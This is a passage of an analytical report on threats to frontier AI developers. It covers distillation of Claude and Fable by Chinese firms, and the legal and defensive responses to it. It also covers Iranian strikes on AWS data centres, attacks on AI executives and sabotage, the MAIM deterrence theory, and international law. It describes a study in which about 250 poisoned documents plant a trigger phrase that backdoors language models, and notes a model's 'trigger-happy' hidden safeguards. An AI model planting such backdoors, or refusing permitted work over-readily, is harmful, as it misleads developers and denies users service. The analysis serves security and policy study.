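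Some Chinese advances, such as the new designs DeepSeek published that make models cheaper to run, can't have come from Claude's answers, because replies to coding questions don't contain such designs. But Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, sees no reason to expect companies with less computing power to find new methods much faster than those with more. If so, Chinese companies that keep up are probably learning a good deal from others, although they can do that by reading papers and hiring people as well as by training on other models' answers.

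K3's weaknesses don't show how much Moonshot copied from Fable either. British and American government testers found that K3 performed well below other frontier models at cyberattacks, Axios reports. That could be because Moonshot copied little from Fable, or because Fable screens requests about cybersecurity, which would have made hacking skills hard to copy.

Distillation probably helped Chinese companies catch up quickly in the skills they targeted, especially coding and the use of software tools, and helped less with other skills. It is easier to defend calling distillation one factor in their progress than the main reason for it, though the evidence doesn't rule out that it was the main reason for a company such as MiniMax.

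Stopping all copying from American companies might change less than the US government hopes. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best openly published models are now good enough to train other models. A developer can run such a model on its own computers, where no American company sees the questions. If the open model was itself trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's skill would pass to the new model without its developer contacting Anthropic.

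### Is it illegal?

Distillation itself is not illegal, and companies everywhere use it, often on their own models. Kratsios, of the White House, praises "legitimate" distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models, and objects to copying that is large-scale, covert and aimed at proprietary technology. Lambert, in *The Distillation Panic* (2026), argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" conflates a technique that every laboratory uses with abuses such as jailbreaking and false identities. His distinction is useful because existing law is most likely to apply to the abuses.

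Copyright gives the American companies little protection. Several AI experts quoted by Shen pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, and Fudan University finds no clear precedent on whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property. Trade-secret law is also hard to apply, because it is hard to call an answer secret after showing it to a paying customer. The companies have a stronger trade-secret claim when a copier uses trickery to extract reasoning that they hide.

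The remaining protection is the company's contract with its users. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms, and the company can ban or perhaps sue them for breaking them. But a contract binds only the parties to it. An AI developer that buys answers from a reseller who opened the account may never have agreed to the terms, and neither may a student who downloads a public collection of Claude's answers. Even if a Chinese company did accept the terms, an American company would have trouble enforcing a judgment against it in China.

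The terms also apply to people whom nobody accuses of spying. A reader responding to Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models used to worry a great deal about these clauses. If the law treated every breach of the terms as theft, the largest AI companies could decide who may compete with them.

The companies' own record also weakens their moral case. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A judge in that case had held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use. If one company may train on books it has bought, it is not obvious why another may not train on answers it has bought, except that it agreed by contract not to.

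### Three countermeasures and who pays for them

The advisory recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers and share intelligence with each other.

The agencies suggest detecting copying by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A start-up running an honest experiment can produce the same patterns. Even an accurate detector would flag many honest accounts, because copiers are rare. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them run by copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers' accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 copiers' accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones.

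Identity checks help limit copying, but they take time and reduce privacy. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because account networks often exploited those routes. These customers are also the least able to spend weeks proving their identity.

Altering answers is the most troubling of the three measures. The agencies want companies to "subtly alter responses" so that the copier's training data becomes less useful. An honest user mistaken for a copier also gets a worse answer without knowing it. They may build software on that answer, and a scientist testing the model may publish false results.

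Anthropic had run into this problem three months earlier, when it launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against some uses. After complaints, it apologised for "the wrong trade-off" and began visibly sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguards as protection against distillation, though Anthropic's post refers more broadly to developing frontier language models. Fortune reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, also found the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

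The agencies' advice amounts to doing deliberately what Anthropic apologised for. Their reason is that a visible switch to a weaker model tells copiers they have been caught, and they can then move to another account. But the advisory also describes copiers who test answers for tampering, so the best-organised ones might notice altered answers, while an ordinary customer almost certainly wouldn't. A visible refusal or a visible switch seems better, even if it warns copiers.

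The case for sharing intelligence is the strongest of the three, because copiers spread their requests over several companies and cloud services, so none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. According to a Just Security article, the exchange was still limited in April because the companies were unsure what competition law lets rivals tell each other. The article recommends that the government confirm that narrow cooperation is lawful, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

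If AI companies share their suspicions about customers, a researcher whom Anthropic wrongly suspects could also lose access to OpenAI's and Google's models, without learning why or whom to ask. The companies could reduce that risk by sharing only technical signs of an account network, such as its internet addresses and payment patterns, and by each doing its own investigation before banning anyone.

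## Physical attacks and sabotage

Some attackers try to disable a company's assets, unlike a rival that copies its model and leaves the company with the original. In 2026, Iran openly attacked commercial data centres, and someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of an AI executive.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS rents out computing power to businesses and governments, including the American military. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute,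 which advises data-centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

Cloud companies plan for accidents. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, two or more would fail together in about 0.03 per cent of weeks. But failures are not independent when an enemy chooses the targets. The March strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once.

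Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Two days after the strikes, Chan described it as localised and limited. In April, Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, wrote of "widespread regional and global disruptions". Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. These failures fit a serious regional outage better than a global one.

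In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

In early April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed a further attack on Amazon's centre in Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. On 21 July the IRGC said it had "destroyed" the site with cruise missiles, but Bahrain said its air defences had intercepted the attack.

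AWS's public status page could not show whether Iran's July claim of a cruise missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain was true, because it had listed Bahrain as disrupted since 1 March, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Nine days after the claim, The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reported that satellite images supported it. The missiles therefore probably hit something, but so far only Iran has claimed that the destruction was total.

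Iran's explanations for the attacks changed over time. In March, its Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In April, the IRGC presented its attack as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, reports that the July attack was a response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

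The strikes' military effect is unknown. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, and Kahn cites reports that it used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on that cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But Just Security found no public information on whether the military used the data centres that were struck. AWS has not reported the loss of any frontier model's weights. The strikes are strong evidence that a state can put commercial data centres out of action for months, but much weaker evidence that it can set back a leading AI developer.

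### The companies Iran named

On 31 March the IRGC threatened 18 companies, all named in IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. Six are known mainly for software, online services or AI (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Palantir and G42) and seven for chips, computers or network equipment (Nvidia, Intel, Apple, Dell, IBM, HP and Cisco). The other five are Boeing, Tesla, GE, Spire Solution and the bank JP Morgan. The IRGC called American computing and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre of those workplaces to evacuate.

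Quartz describes all 18 companies as American, but G42 is an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Amazon is not on the list, but the IRGC claimed an attack on the company's Bahrain site within two days.

OpenAI was not on the list either. On 3 April an IRGC general released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web (2026). The video showed night-vision footage of the site, but a campus that size can't be hidden, so the footage is better evidence of Iran's intentions than of its spying.

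Data centres are also fragile. Their fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders, and much of the cooling and power equipment stands outside. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

A developer can keep copies of its model's weights in several places, so bombing one building need not destroy the model, but any chips destroyed there would have to be replaced. If a company's computing capacity normally doubles every year, it would need about four months of growth to recover from losing a fifth of that capacity, and a year to recover from losing half. Recovery could take longer if chips or power equipment are scarce.

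### Attacks on people and offices

Individuals have far less destructive power than Iran, but they can reach people whom a company can't easily replace.

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The bomb set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. About an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

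Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes petrol bombs, and with damaging property with explosives. The state charges included attempted murder and arson. According to the federal complaint, he carried a document that warned of human extinction through AI and advocated killing AI executives. His public defender said he had been in a mental-health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him.

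The suspect had posted in the online chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Anyone could join the forum, and there is no public evidence that the group or its members encouraged him. He shared the group's fear that AI could cause human extinction, but so do some senior people at AI companies.

Two days later, police arrested two other people over gunfire near Altman's house and initially booked them for negligent discharge of a gun. That offence doesn't require a target, so the incident is poor evidence of a second attack on him.

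OpenAI had already told its San Francisco staff to stay inside in November 2025 because of a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted one of its members and that it had warned the police and AI companies about him.

Local politicians can become targets too. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt. The motive may have had little to do with AI, since many residents oppose data centres over their electricity use, water use or noise.

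These incidents are too few and too varied to establish a trend, but they show that an attacker of this kind needs almost no money or skill. Most of these attackers would fall into OC1, the amateur category on RAND's scale, although the scale was designed for theft and is of little use for assessing attackers who are willing to go to prison.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Drone strikes and petrol bombs are obvious. A covert saboteur would rather have the victim blame its own mistakes.

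One method of sabotage is to corrupt a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to make models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase. For the largest model, these documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

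The study is evidence against the natural assumption that larger models, which learn from more data, need proportionally more poisoned documents. But it tested only a simple effect, gibberish output, and only on models far below frontier size. A saboteur would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might remove the effect.

The best-known case of equipment tampering is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. A similar attack on an AI company might make chips fail more often or introduce small errors into their calculations.

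A company might struggle to notice sabotage of a large training run, because such runs are often interrupted anyway. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Most had ordinary hardware causes. If sabotage added one failure a day, the total would rise by only about 13 per cent, and an engineer could easily attribute the increase to a bad batch of parts.

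Attackers can also use the cruder method of cutting the power. In January 2026 arsonists burned high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin and left about 45,000 households without electricity in midwinter, some for days. A letter claiming responsibility in the name of the far-left Volcano Group included complaints about AI's energy use, but the attack did not hit a frontier AI developer. After a power cut, a developer can usually resume a training run from the last saved copy, so it loses the work done since that copy and the time the repair takes.

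At least one AI developer has publicly confirmed being sabotaged, though no foreign government was behind it. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

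No state is publicly known to have covertly sabotaged a frontier developer's training. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, even weaker than it is for theft of model weights. A stolen model may eventually turn up somewhere, but a training run that sabotage has made slightly worse looks like an ordinary disappointing result.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

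Some people hope that states will be able to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They are concerned with *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It rests on five steps:

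1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would lose in either case, so they would rather stop the project than wait for the result.
3. They can learn enough about the project, mainly through spying, to act in time.
4. They can disable it at an acceptable cost.
5. Each government knows this, so none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence on its own.

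Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage already deters the leading AI powers from seeking dominance over one another. They expect a state worried about a rival's AI project to begin by spying on it, then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage the training. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would be a later step, which they think is probably unnecessary.

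The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on its judgement of what a rival's computers may soon be able to do. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack.

Jason Ross Arnold focuses on that judgement in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph buildings, but a breakthrough in methods may leave no trace outside. A state may therefore miss a breakthrough and act too late, or start a conflict over one that never happened. Even a careful intelligence service that assessed ten projects a year, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging each one dangerous, would have a 92 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm within five years.

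Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or precise red lines. AI companies have many employees and use ordinary office software, so foreign intelligence services have many ways to watch them. The original paper also proposes a specific danger sign, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves.

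Recent breaches support part of this reply. Cathedral's testers got into Anthropic's workplace chat, and Ding copied Google's documents for a year without being caught. But MAIM depends on companies staying easy to spy on. A developer that reached RAND's highest security level would protect its weights, but it would also prevent rivals from seeing what is supposed to reassure or alarm them. Agreed inspections could replace some of the spying, if governments that distrust each other accepted them.

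Another objection is that developers can disperse or bury their facilities. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that attacks could reliably stop a determined rival. The Gulf strikes partly support this view, since most AWS customers were able to carry on in other regions. But a frontier training run needs far more closely connected chips than a bank's website does, and building underground takes years, during which rivals can see the work. Dispersing or burying facilities also doesn't stop an insider from corrupting the training.

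Escalation is the hardest problem. An American or Chinese leader might treat a strike on a data centre at home as an act of war, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss the possible steps of escalation in advance, so that each side recognises a limited attack as limited. They also recommend building data centres far from cities. They argue that the risk of escalation has to be weighed against the risk of letting one state seize superintelligence, which could be worse.

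That comparison only helps if leaders believe superintelligence is close and would be decisive. If they don't, they won't risk a war to prevent it, and the threat isn't credible. Covert sabotage may delay a project, but it can't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for a software bug.

Iran's attacks are a poor test of MAIM because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence project. They support the fourth step, but only for individual buildings. The IRGC's explanation for July also shows how one attack on infrastructure can provoke another. The third step, seeing the danger in time, has the least evidence, and the rest of the theory depends on it.

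### When the target is a company

MAIM is a theory about governments, but in the United States private companies own most of the data centres that a rival would want to disable. A company could cross a foreign government's red line without knowing where that line was. It can't negotiate a truce or threaten to retaliate, and its own government might decide not to go to war over a damaged data centre.

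After a failed training run, a company's engineers may need weeks to tell sabotage from a fault, and the company may not want to alarm investors with a suspicion it can't prove. But its government needs to hear about that suspicion early if it is to respond to the right country.

Attacks would harm many people who had no say in them. AWS's customers in the Gulf included banks and delivery services, and customers with data only in the worst-hit UAE zone permanently lost access to it. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so a company might have to bear much of the loss itself or ask a government for help.

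Military protection could put data centres at greater risk. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, suggests that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defence. The New York Sun reports that the head of a defence technology company advises civilian businesses to coordinate with the armed forces. This may be sensible for a site that Iran has already attacked. But a data centre with missile batteries beside it looks more like a military base, and a building used for military purposes can lose its legal protection as a civilian object. A company can refuse military contracts to avoid losing that protection, but a rival that fears the company's next model may still attack.

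## What international law covers and what it leaves out

International rules cover strategic AI technology only in part. General rules on spying, theft, sabotage and armed attack apply whatever the target is. The protection of civilian objects in war, for example, applies to AI companies without mentioning AI. These rules are far stricter with private thieves than with governments. There are almost no international rules on who may hold, sell or use a powerful model.

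A treaty binds the states that join it. *Customary law* binds all states, and comes from what they regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. Governments also make political promises, such as voluntary norms, which are not legally binding.

### Spying

No general rule of international law forbids governments from spying in peacetime. Nearly every state punishes people who spy on it, but many also spy on others, so state practice has been too inconsistent to create a customary ban. Some treaties restrict particular methods. For example, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires embassy staff to respect local law and allows the host country to expel a diplomat who tries to recruit an engineer at an AI company.

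States disagree about whether a remote break-in violates *sovereignty*, a state's authority over its own territory. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle and not a separate ban on cyber operations, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. The African Union said in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory is unlawful. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known academic guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that physically damaging equipment could violate sovereignty but disagreed about operations that only copy data.

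Stealing model weights means copying them. If an intelligence service copied them over the internet from a data centre in Virginia, the theft would be illegal under the African Union's reading of international law but quite possibly legal under Britain's. The theft would be harder to defend if an agent entered the United States and plugged a device into the server, because more lawyers regard secret official work on foreign soil as a violation.

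### Intervention, force and war

The rule of *non-intervention* forbids one state from coercing another on matters each state may decide for itself, such as economic or defence policy. Copying a model coerces nobody, because the company still has the model and its government can still set its own policies.

Whether sabotage is unlawful is harder to decide. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that the United States could sometimes lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. In their view, legality depends on the intended result. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a choice that belongs to it, might amount to coercion, whereas a narrower operation might not. The same argument applies to a Chinese operation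 against an American company. A government that regards sovereignty as a rule in its own right would object to operations that Corn and Jensen would allow.

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. Many lawyers judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so malicious software that wrecked thousands of chips might count as force, as a missile strike with the same result certainly would. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. They note that many people consider Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, but that no state had called it one when they wrote.

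This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory of deterrence by sabotage, because its later steps include missile strikes. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States couldn't lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre in self-defence merely because the models there were improving. China couldn't lawfully bomb an American one for that reason either. A deterrent that depends on an illegal act can still work, but a government that carried out the threat would struggle to persuade others that its attack was limited and justified.

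During a war, attackers may aim only at *military objectives*, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with that advantage. Iran and the United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that contains this wording, but the basic distinction between civilian and military objects binds them as customary law. A data centre that runs both a bank's website and a targeting system may qualify as a military objective, so the legality of Iran's strikes in the Gulf depends on unpublished facts about how the targets were used.

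The law of war protects buildings better than data. The *Tallinn Manual* records a majority view that data is not an "object", so erasing a civilian company's model weights without damaging any equipment might not count as an attack on a civilian object. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that this view would leave essential civilian data with too little protection. Copying the weights would be easier to justify, since the law of war allows armies to gather information about an enemy.

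### The UN's eleven norms

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains the most widely endorsed rules on how states should behave online. Experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on it by consensus. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the General Assembly then agreed, also by consensus, that the report should guide all states. It recommends the following norms:

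| | What states should do | Bearing on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make computer networks more stable and prevent harmful practices | Very general |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution | Discourages hasty accusations |
| c | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Applies to states that shelter hackers, if the hacking counts as such an act |
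| d | Exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal use | Useful against gangs |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Limits how governments watch staff and users |
| f | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public, contrary to international law | Sabotage, if the facility is critical |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure | A job for the company's own government |
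| h | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Help during an attack |
| i | Protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Attacks through suppliers |
| j | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | Flaws that researchers or AI models find |
| k | Not harm another state's computer emergency teams, or use their own for attacks | Only indirect |

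No norm on the list mentions the theft of trade secrets. Norm (f) concerns damage, so it doesn't cover theft that leaves systems working. It also applies only to critical infrastructure. The report invites governments to share their views of what that includes, but other states don't have to accept a government's decision to add AI data centres. A cloud region that runs payment systems has a good claim to qualify, but a cluster of chips that trains unreleased models has a weaker one because it doesn't yet provide a service to the public.

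The norms also explicitly avoid prohibiting anything that international law otherwise permits, so they do not change the rules on ordinary spying. Norm (f) forbids only sabotage that already violates a state's obligations, so it adds political weight to an existing rule without extending it.

### The promises about commercial theft

Two months later, on 25 September 2015, the Obama administration (2015) announced a separate understanding on commercial theft with China's president, Xi Jinping. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and companies' other private data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015).

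Most cases depend on those last words. A Chinese or American agency would break the promise if it stole a model so that a favoured company could sell a copy, but not if it wanted the model for code-breaking or for assessing a rival's weapons. This distinction is very hard to apply to AI, because the same model can serve both purposes and only the thief knows which one it intended. The promise also covers only theft through computer networks, so bribing an employee to carry out a hard drive probably doesn't break it.

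The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia and India, adopted a similar statement that November. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the Washington summit laid the foundation for an international norm against commercial cyber-theft. Neither statement is a treaty or has a procedure for dealing with violations.

The evidence that the agreement reduced theft is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that it was seeing far fewer break-ins by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in 2014, a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. China denied stealing trade secrets. The agreement may have reduced theft for a while, or it may have come when Chinese hackers were already being reorganised and becoming more careful.

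### Trade secrets

The strongest treaty rule on stolen know-how belongs to trade law. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China, Russia and the United States. Its Article 39 requires them to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must meet three conditions:

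- it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights and algorithmic insights can meet all three conditions, though a company with careless security might fail the last. The article also covers buyers who knew, or were grossly negligent in failing to know, that the seller had obtained the secret dishonestly. But if a thief publishes the weights, they are no longer secret. The company can still pursue the thief, but it will have trouble stopping strangers from using the file.

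TRIPS works through national courts. It obliges China to give an American company a way to sue in China, and the United States to do the same for a Chinese one. It is much less clear whether TRIPS restrains a government that steals secrets in another country. The American legal scholar David Fidler argued in 2013 that a state would struggle to build a WTO case against economic espionage, because TRIPS concerns protection within each member's own territory.

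Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the government accused can invoke an exception for its essential security interests. If it loses, it can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped functioning in December 2019, and this may leave the dispute unresolved. TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale, so countries don't have to make trade-secret theft a crime.

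### Two cybercrime treaties

Criminal law fills some of that gap. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires states to make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, intercept private data, or damage data and systems. They must also help each other investigate. The Council of Europe adopted the convention in 2001, and it took effect on 1 July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June. They include the United States but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

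All four of those countries have signed a newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. A signature alone doesn't oblige a government to change its criminal law, and the treaty isn't in force. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories on 4 December but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. India signed in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States had not signed when Propp wrote. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

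The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) would cover many of the ways attackers could reach a model's weights. Article 7 deals with entering a system "without right". Article 8 covers intercepting private transmissions, including the electromagnetic signals that leak from computers, a method listed in RAND's threat model. Other articles ban interfering with data or systems and dealing in stolen passwords to commit these offences.

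The article on theft is a poor fit for the copying of a model. It applies when someone, seeking to gain money or property, causes another person "a loss of property" by altering data, interfering with a system or deceiving someone online. A company still has its model after a thief copies it. A prosecutor could argue that the company has lost the value of exclusive possession, but a court might disagree, so illegal access is a simpler charge.

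A charge of illegal access may not work against an insider. Linwei Ding copied Google documents that his job gave him access to, and a defence lawyer could argue that he never entered a system without right. American prosecutors used trade-secret law instead. The UN convention lets countries narrow the offence further, and Azerbaijan has already done so. It will punish illegal access only if the intruder got past security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose.

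Both conventions require governments to punish people but do not forbid governments themselves to steal. A government is very unlikely to prosecute its own intelligence officers for following orders, and the UN convention does not require it to extradite them. All three states that have ratified the UN convention have refused to let other parties take disputes about it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for cases between states.

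### Rules on the technology itself

Export controls come closest to an international rule on who may have AI technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the controls of 42 countries on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty, and each member decides for itself what to license. China isn't a member. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which does belong, can block additions to its control lists.

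The Wassenaar lists adopted up to the end of 2024 cover some advanced chips and computers but have no entry for the weights of a general-purpose AI model. They could cover narrower systems. For example, one entry covers software specially designed to generate or deliver certain hacking tools, which might include a model trained for exactly that purpose. A general-purpose model that can also write exploits was not specially designed to do so. The lists also exempt software and technology in the public domain, so they would not stop a company from publishing its weights. Individual countries can add their own controls, as they do for chips.

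The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no rules on the theft of AI models. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. These exceptions cover much of what makes AI strategically valuable.

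In November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. As The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Such rules could limit how an army uses an AI model, but they wouldn't settle whether it may steal one.

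Talks between China and the United States moved quickly in 2026 but produced little law. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials formally discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time in September. The two leaders met in Washington later that month, and both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would follow by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

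Two months later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, as published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for cooperation against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions stolen models. Disputes over AI chips and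 export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. This limit makes it easier for governments to agree to talk, but it keeps spying and sabotage largely off the agenda.

### When a state answers for someone else

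A state is responsible for its own acts, so a government that complains about a theft has to establish two things: that the theft broke an international obligation, and that the thief's conduct legally counts as the other state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests for the second point in 2001. Its articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Conduct counts as the state's if

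- an *organ* of the state, such as an army or intelligence service, acted in its official role, even if it exceeded its orders
- a person or company was using official powers that national law had given it
- a person or group was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control
- the state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own.

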